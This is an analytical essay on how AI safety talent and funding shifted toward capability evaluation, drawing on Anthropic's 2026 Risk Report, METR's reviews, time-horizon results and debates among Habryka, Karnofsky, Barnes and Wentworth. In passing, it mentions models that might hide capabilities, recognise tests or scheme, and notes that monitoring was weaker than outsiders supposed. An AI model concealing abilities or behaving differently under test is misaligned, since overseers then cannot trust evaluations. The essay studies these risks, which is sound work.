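Arguments for safety still relied mainly on capability evidence in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on misalignment first on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It later claims that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. Anthropic listed several ways it might be wrong, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believed, and that their capabilities or propensities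 might change suddenly as they grow.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models of July 2026 was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

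METR called the review "relatively lightweight", and it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing the review, but removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. METR's reviewers were therefore free to criticise, though they had less information than the METR staff who later worked inside Anthropic.

This is good evidence that capability tests had considerable value in 2026. If evaluators hadn't known roughly what the models could do, METR would have had little basis for thinking the risk was low. But limited capability is a temporary reason to think so, because each new model weakens it, and the other reasons weren't yet strong enough to replace it.

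METR's work on automated AI research already showed signs of this. In May 2026 METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. After seeing much more private evidence, METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, adds that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But they suggest that a company and an evaluator with access to the same evidence can still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

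Two weeks later METR published new results on the time horizon of public models, which, like AISI's measure for cyber tasks, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. It had been about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with answers that a computer can check, the best public models reached up to 27 hours.

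At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so tasks ten times longer than today's models can manage will make a useful test for roughly a year. Longer tests are also more expensive, because evaluators have to measure how long people take to do them. A 27-hour task takes a skilled tester more than three working days, and a reliable estimate requires more than one tester.

One of the original researchers explained for METR (2026) that a time horizon measures how much human work an AI system can replace in one go, not how long the system can work alone. The same researcher thought that many people overstated how precise the measurements were. Horizons currently double in less than four months, so an estimate that could be off by a factor of two could be off by that much progress. That may be precise enough for following a trend, but it is a problem for a company that must decide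 whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

Some of the most important abilities are the hardest to score. A computer can easily check whether a program runs, but not whether someone has chosen a good research direction. METR therefore added tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower starting level.

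These results give reasons to value extra evaluation work both less and more. Tests stop being useful sooner and cost more to replace, so a given amount of work achieves less. But companies are relying on capability evidence that will soon stop being reassuring, and in November 2026 models still couldn't design the replacement tests. An extra evaluator is probably worth more than in 2023 if they can measure research judgement or find abilities that a model is hiding, and probably worth less if they add another set of questions with known answers.

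## Did policy demand decide where people went?

A belief about how hard alignment is can make evaluation a sensible choice even if nobody chose it for that reason. The table compares what happened in six cases.

| Case | Start | First source of demand | Stated reason | Reliance on a view about difficulty | After demand changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2022 | Its founders, who hoped companies would adopt their tests | Find out whether AI models could kill everyone | Some: a delay helps only if researchers can use it to solve alignment | Took on company risk reports and AI incidents |
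| Apollo Research | May 2023 | Laws its founders expected | Catch deceptive models before release | Strong: researchers must be able to find and fix the faults | Put research on scheming first and became a for-profit company |
| Company frameworks | September 2023 | METR's proposal and earlier promises to the White House | Match precautions to abilities | Little: misuse is reason enough | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but kept testing |
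| Britain's AISI | April 2023 | Ministers | Stop relying on the companies' own tests | Little | Outlasted a change of government and kept growing |
| The US institute | Late 2023 | The Biden administration | Test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks (its current mission) | Little | Kept testing but published less about American models |
| Open Philanthropy's benchmark grants | November 2023 | Its own staff, who expected rules based on tests | Settle disputes about how capable AI will become | Little | Asked for more tests in 2025, but made most of its largest recent grants for other work |

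Requests from governments and companies don't fully explain why people went to METR and Apollo to build tests. METR also helped shape those requests. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), by METR's policy director, describes how METR develops tests while its policy team works on the thresholds at which companies should tighten their security. In 2024 METR commented on two drafts of federal guidance and asked the US institute to say more about how testers can bring out a model's full abilities. By May 2024 it was advertising for engineers to build tests of models' ability to do AI research, five months before Anthropic gave that ability its own threshold.

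METR has also turned down the role of auditor, which would have suited an organisation that only followed demand. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's top priority is the science of evaluation and that it can succeed at this without being an auditor. METR called its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots and asked people not to describe them as audits.

The demand explanation fits Britain's AISI and Open Philanthropy's grants much better. Ministers created half the jobs across the three specialist evaluators. University groups wrote benchmarks once Open Philanthropy offered money for them, and they didn't need a particular view on alignment to do so.

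Policy demand therefore explains the growth of evaluation better than its beginning. Founders started METR and Apollo because of what they believed about AI, including what they believed governments would do. Most later jobs depended on someone wanting the results, but that doesn't show why people took those jobs. Unlike the founders, most employees never published their reasons, and much of the available evidence about those employees comes from a 2026 argument between people who had helped build the field or had opposed its plans.

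### The bet on conditional promises

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Karnofsky (2026) explained the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the site, replied that he thought the news discredited a plan that had shaped the whole field.

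In Habryka's account, people worried about AI had to decide around 2023 what to ask governments for. He and some others wanted direct limits, such as a cap on the computing power a company could use to train a model. Another group thought officials weren't ready to hear this and preferred if-then commitments, which even a sceptic could accept. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo would measure what models could do, and people inside companies and governments would negotiate what had to happen if a model showed a given capability.

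Habryka wrote that this decision did more than any other to determine where talent went in AI safety. He said evaluation became the most popular and prestigious work in the field, and he considered the whole effort a huge waste of resources. He wanted people to campaign instead for rules that would take effect immediately.

Habryka's account doesn't quite fit either the demand explanation or the belief explanation. He thought governments had hardly asked for evaluations, so the people he described were trying to create demand rather than respond to it. They chose this work because they believed officials and companies would agree to conditional rules more readily than to immediate ones, rather than because of how hard they thought alignment was.

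Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives much the same history and quotes an exchange about recruitment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, said that Anthropic had used its promises to recruit people concerned about safety. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy had played some role, but thought that talk of Anthropic not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. This is decent evidence that conditional promises affected where some people worked, though those people joined an AI company rather than an independent evaluator.

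Karnofsky disputed Habryka's history, replying that the emphasis on evaluation came before if-then commitments and had probably attracted more resources at almost every point. He said tests had several uses that didn't depend on commitments, and he didn't think most people in AI safety worked on either. In his post, he recalled that there was already a lot of interest in testing for dangerous capabilities when he and METR developed their proposal in 2023. They had hoped to get evaluators to connect those capabilities to specific threats.

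Habryka accepted that METR had emphasised evaluation first, but said that evaluation hadn't yet become fashionable. He had assessed METR and Apollo for grants and talked to many people who were thinking of joining one of them. He remembered the case for conditional promises as central to those conversations, though he said he wasn't overwhelmingly confident about this.

Karnofsky is right about the order of public events. METR tested GPT-4 about half a year before any company published a safety framework. But the two ideas are harder to separate than his reply suggests. Barnes had already argued in her early 2023 talk that good tests would let companies make conditional promises to each other. Someone who joined METR that spring could have done so to help make those promises possible, before any company had made one.

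Only Habryka offered evidence about why people joined, and it is weak. He was recalling conversations from up to three years earlier, about a plan he had opposed. Karnofsky had helped design the plan and now worked at the company that had just revised it, so he also had reasons to prefer his own version. Neither produced notes, applications or letters from the time.

Karnofsky's description of the political mood makes Habryka's account more plausible. He wrote that the first of these policies appeared when hopes for strict regulation were near their peak. Leading AI researchers had recently begun to warn the public about catastrophe, an American executive order was on its way, and the British summit, where King Charles would compare AI to the invention of fire, was about to begin. Karnofsky thought anyone extrapolating from that year would have expected 2026 to be very different from how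 it turned out, and people choosing jobs in late 2023 were presumably extrapolating too.

Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about what politicians had wanted since then. Habryka saw more interest in direct measures, such as proposals to halt data centre construction and SB 1047, an unsuccessful California bill that would have made developers liable for some harms. Karnofsky saw almost no interest in slowing AI down immediately, and more in rules built around tests, such as California's SB 53 and the European code of practice. Habryka cited the European AI Act in support of his view, since it imposes duties on every leading developer whether or not a dangerous capability has appeared. Someone who had campaigned for a conditional treaty thought there was no appetite for either approach, and wished the money spent on evaluation had gone to public awareness and lobbying.

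If Karnofsky is right, evaluators were supplying something lawmakers had some use for, whereas Habryka's view implies that they were mainly meeting a demand from within their own community. The European code supports Karnofsky's view a little better than California's law does, since that law lets developers choose how much testing they promise.

Another participant thought the argument was partly out of date, because METR and Apollo had both moved away from the strategy Habryka described at least a year earlier. Habryka said he was confused about what METR had moved to. Most of its effort seemed to go into measuring time horizons, which he thought was useful, though he couldn't see exactly how it would make the world safer. As he saw it, evaluators had gone back to informing officials and the public when conditional promises stopped looking like a route to regulation. They had kept the people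 and money those promises had attracted.

That would mean many people stayed after their original reason for joining had weakened. Belief in the work could explain why they stayed, but so could rising demand for other kinds of evaluation, or ordinary reasons such as colleagues and pay. Habryka also thought that some had considered in advance how useful the work would be if the original plan failed.

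### What the 60% guess measures

One participant objected that Habryka had exaggerated how much effort went into conditional promises, because plenty of people had kept studying misalignment or developing ways to reduce it, for example at Redwood Research. Habryka answered that "most" was roughly accurate, and guessed that around 60% of talent and funding had moved to plans of this kind.

Habryka's figure and McAleese's count, in which evaluators make up 17% of the field, can both be right because they measure different things. McAleese counted technical staff at organisations labelled as evaluators. Habryka also included money and the people who wrote or negotiated the promises, many of whom don't do technical research.

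Habryka was also describing where resources were moving, while McAleese counted where people were in 2025. Suppose a field of 200 people, none of them in evaluation, hires 100 more, and 60 of those go into evaluation. Evaluation then accounts for 60% of the new hires but only 20% of the field. McAleese's data show a similar contrast, since the three evaluators account for 74% of the staff at organisations founded in 2023.

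Habryka and McAleese also disagree about how much of the field works at its main employer, Anthropic. Habryka thought almost half of all AI safety talent worked there. McAleese puts 40 of the field's 604 full-time equivalent staff there, or about 7%.

Habryka's later replies weaken his guess about talent. He first wrote that most of Anthropic's safety work in 2024 and 2025 had centred on its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky, who mainly worked on that policy at Anthropic, said this didn't sound remotely right. He said the policy had given a lot of the work a framework, but the work would have made sense without it. Habryka conceded that he had overstated the proportion and lowered his estimate to 15–20% of the work at Anthropic.

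If half of the field's talent works at Anthropic and 15% to 20% of that work is due to the policy, that part of Anthropic's work accounts for 7.5% to 10% of the field's talent. Even if everyone outside Anthropic worked on tests or conditional promises, the total would be 57.5% to 60%. Many of them clearly did other things, so the actual share must have been much lower.

Habryka said at one point that he was leaving out the AI companies, which avoids this problem. But excluding the staff McAleese assigns to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI raises the evaluators' share only from 17% to 19%. Policy staff would have to account for most of the remaining gap, and nobody has counted how many of them worked on conditional promises.

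His guess is more plausible for money, at least for a short period. According to an unconfirmed estimate by Longterm Wiki, evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2024, or about $34 million. That is about 20% of the funder's own, broader total for that year.

### Who gave up other work

Habryka's complaint was about lost opportunities, so it matters what the evaluators would otherwise have done. Beth Barnes replied that METR hadn't taken much of the community's experienced technical talent. She thought only two or three of its current employees had full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining. She kept track of this when hiring because she didn't want to pull people away from other good work.

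Another participant, who disagreed, recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and named 14 of them. They included Lawrence Chan, who had worked at Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center; Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2022; and Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy since at least 2018. The participant thought these people would probably have been working on a related project if METR hadn't existed.

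Barnes went through the names on the list. METR had hired Nikola Jurkovic straight after his undergraduate degree and Hjalmar Wijk partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Others had worked in policy or grantmaking, or had held only short fellowships. She had been counting Chan and Daniel Filan, and she added David Rein, who wasn't on the list but whom she considered the clearest example. She accepted that people could count her and Cotra, and she wasn't sure about Kwa.

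By her standard, three to six people had left full-time technical safety work. If the 14 names were about half the staff, METR had roughly 30 employees, so this was 10% to 20% of them. Barnes acknowledged that her original wording was an overstatement, but she still thought METR had done little harm to the supply of technical researchers.

Barnes's comparison with Anthropic makes that conclusion more convincing. From memory, she named 30 people there who had previously worked on safety full-time, 21 of them on teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and nine at universities or nonprofits. She expected to be wrong about two or so. Another participant agreed that METR had not significantly reduced the supply of technical talent, whereas Anthropic had reduced it massively. Many of the people on Barnes's list still do safety research at Anthropic, so moving there did not necessarily mean leaving the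 field.

Habryka answered that he had never meant only technical researchers. He thought people who can start organisations or explain AI risk to the public were worth more to the field than extra technical staff. He agreed that METR had absorbed fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI, but still ranked METR and Apollo next after the AI companies. Someone pointed out in reply that Britain's AISI was much larger than either, and that Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, probably employed more of these generalists than METR did.

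Barnes and her critics were mostly answering different questions. She counted people who had left a particular kind of job, while her critics cared about what each person would have done otherwise. A graduate with no previous employer can still have given up a career in advocacy, while an experienced researcher may have given up very little. Barnes mentioned that personal constraints had ruled out many other jobs for more than one person on the list.

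Some of METR's recruits might otherwise have worked at AI companies. Barnes has written that METR needs people who could work at the leading companies and that it competes with those companies for them. Hiring such a person takes little from other safety research if they would have worked on making models more capable, but more if they would have joined a company's alignment team.

The list also shows close ties between the evaluators and their funders. Four of the 14 people had come from organisations that fund AI safety work. Cotra had run Open Philanthropy's 2023 benchmark programme, and Jasmine Dhaliwal had been the organisation's chief of staff. Kit Harris had worked for Longview Philanthropy and Joel Becker for Manifund. When people move from funding tests to running them, it makes less sense to treat a funder's demand and an evaluator's beliefs as separate causes.

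Many of METR's staff were involved in AI safety before governments or companies had any use for their results, which partly fits the belief explanation. But their histories don't show how hard they thought alignment was, or why they chose evaluation over other safety work. There is no similar public list of staff for AISI, which hired more people from a wider range of backgrounds.

### Did people choose the easier problem?

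In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most people in the field work on problems because those problems are easy, even when solving them wouldn't remove any likely obstacle to human survival. He compares these people to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he lost them in the park. His explanation requires neither policy demand nor a considered view about difficulty.

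His main argument is about who remains in each area. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each have a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, trying to find out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He has some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

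Bob's story doesn't depend on anyone being lazy or dishonest. Funders can easily see whether he has produced something, but they can hardly tell whether it makes humanity safer. If the same thing happens to hundreds of people, the field fills with people like Bob. Wentworth notes that this would happen whether or not the easy problems were the right ones.

Wentworth also offers a psychological explanation, in which a newcomer glimpses the hardest part of a problem, sees no way to begin, and within seconds turns to something more manageable. The newcomer justifies the choice later, perhaps by deciding that a simpler version will still help or that future AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth blames the way the field recruits, which he thinks has relied on university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. In his view, these clubs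 mostly attract fairly typical science and engineering students, while the hard problems need people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate.

He treats AI companies as a special case. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI but also needs a safety strategy. The executive consults two experts and adopts the views of the one whose ideas can be made to fit with racing. Similarly, a company could favour evaluation because it can test a model without stopping work on the next one.

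Parts of Wentworth's account fit evaluation well, though he doesn't single it out. A new evaluator can have a working test within months, and funders, governments and journalists can all see the result. The experts in the O'Brien survey also thought it would be much easier to make progress in two years on such tests than on eliciting latent knowledge. The Alignment Research Center worked on both, but only the evaluation project grew into a separate organisation with tens of millions of dollars in commitments.

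*Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who built one of METR's tasks, raises a related worry. It argues that METR's graph of time horizons may be the best-known result in AI safety but has been more useful to AI companies and investors than to the public. In January 2026 two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's measurements when they wrote that if there was one exponential trend to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks. The writer of the essay is now less proud of having worked on general capability tests and thinks talented people should do more to change how companies build AI, but praises most of METR's other work, including its tests of how well people can monitor models. The essay shows that a result can become famous while researchers disagree about whether it made anyone safer, and Wentworth expects funders to choose badly in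 that situation.

But evaluation is easy only in that it quickly produces something visible. Evaluators still can't reliably tell whether a model is dangerous, as Anthropic's inconclusive biology trial showed. Several people at METR, including Kwa and Wijk, also had backgrounds in theory, which should have let them try harder problems. They may have moved to evaluation because theory was going badly, as Alice did, or because they thought testing was more urgent.

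Wentworth assumes that most of the field works on easy problems, and links to arguments for this elsewhere. His account is also hard to test by asking people, because he thinks someone who avoids a hard problem will always find a justification, and will find another if a critic defeats the first. If he is right, a researcher's good reason for working on evaluation is not evidence for or against his account.

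Policy demand also tends to coincide with quick results. An official who must report to a minister next year will ask for something evaluators can measure by then. Britain's AISI could publish a trend in cyber abilities after two years, but nobody could have promised a theory of intelligent agents in that time. Demand for evaluation may therefore be one reason the field comes to favour easier problems.

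The two explanations predict different choices when work is in demand or easy, but not both. If people follow demand, they should move into work that governments and companies want even when results come slowly, such as protecting models from the most capable state hackers or testing a model's research judgement. If they prefer quick results, they should avoid that work and enter easy areas that no rule or contract requires.

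Interpretability accounts for most of the staff at the organisations in McAleese's count that were founded in 2024, although the main European and American rules of 2024 and 2025 didn't require companies to do it. Policy demand therefore can't be the only thing that decides where people go. But this doesn't show that people chose interpretability because it was easy. Investors and AI companies had their own reasons to pay for it, and its best-known branch ranked low in the O'Brien survey.

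A better test would need records of when each person applied, what they did before, and which other offers they had. Researchers could compare applications in the months before and after a new rule or grant programme. They would need to include people whom employers and funders rejected, since a staff list includes only those who got jobs. Raters who didn't know which areas later grew would also need to judge how soon a newcomer to each area could expect a visible result. Policy demand would be favoured if applications for tests of AI research rose after companies adopted thresholds for it, while applications for work that offered equally quick results stayed flat.

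The same records could be used to track people who leave. Wentworth's account predicts that researchers give up on hard problems after months without results, even if nothing has changed in government or company policy. The demand explanation predicts that departures cluster around new laws, contracts and grants, and that productive researchers leave too.

A funder could also run an experiment in which it offers people the same salary for three years to work on either evaluation or eliciting latent knowledge, and promises not to judge them on early results. Before they chose, it would ask how hard they expected alignment to be. If many more people than usual chose eliciting latent knowledge, the need to show quick results had probably been keeping them away from it. If their choices closely followed their answers about alignment, that would be the best evidence so far for the belief explanation.
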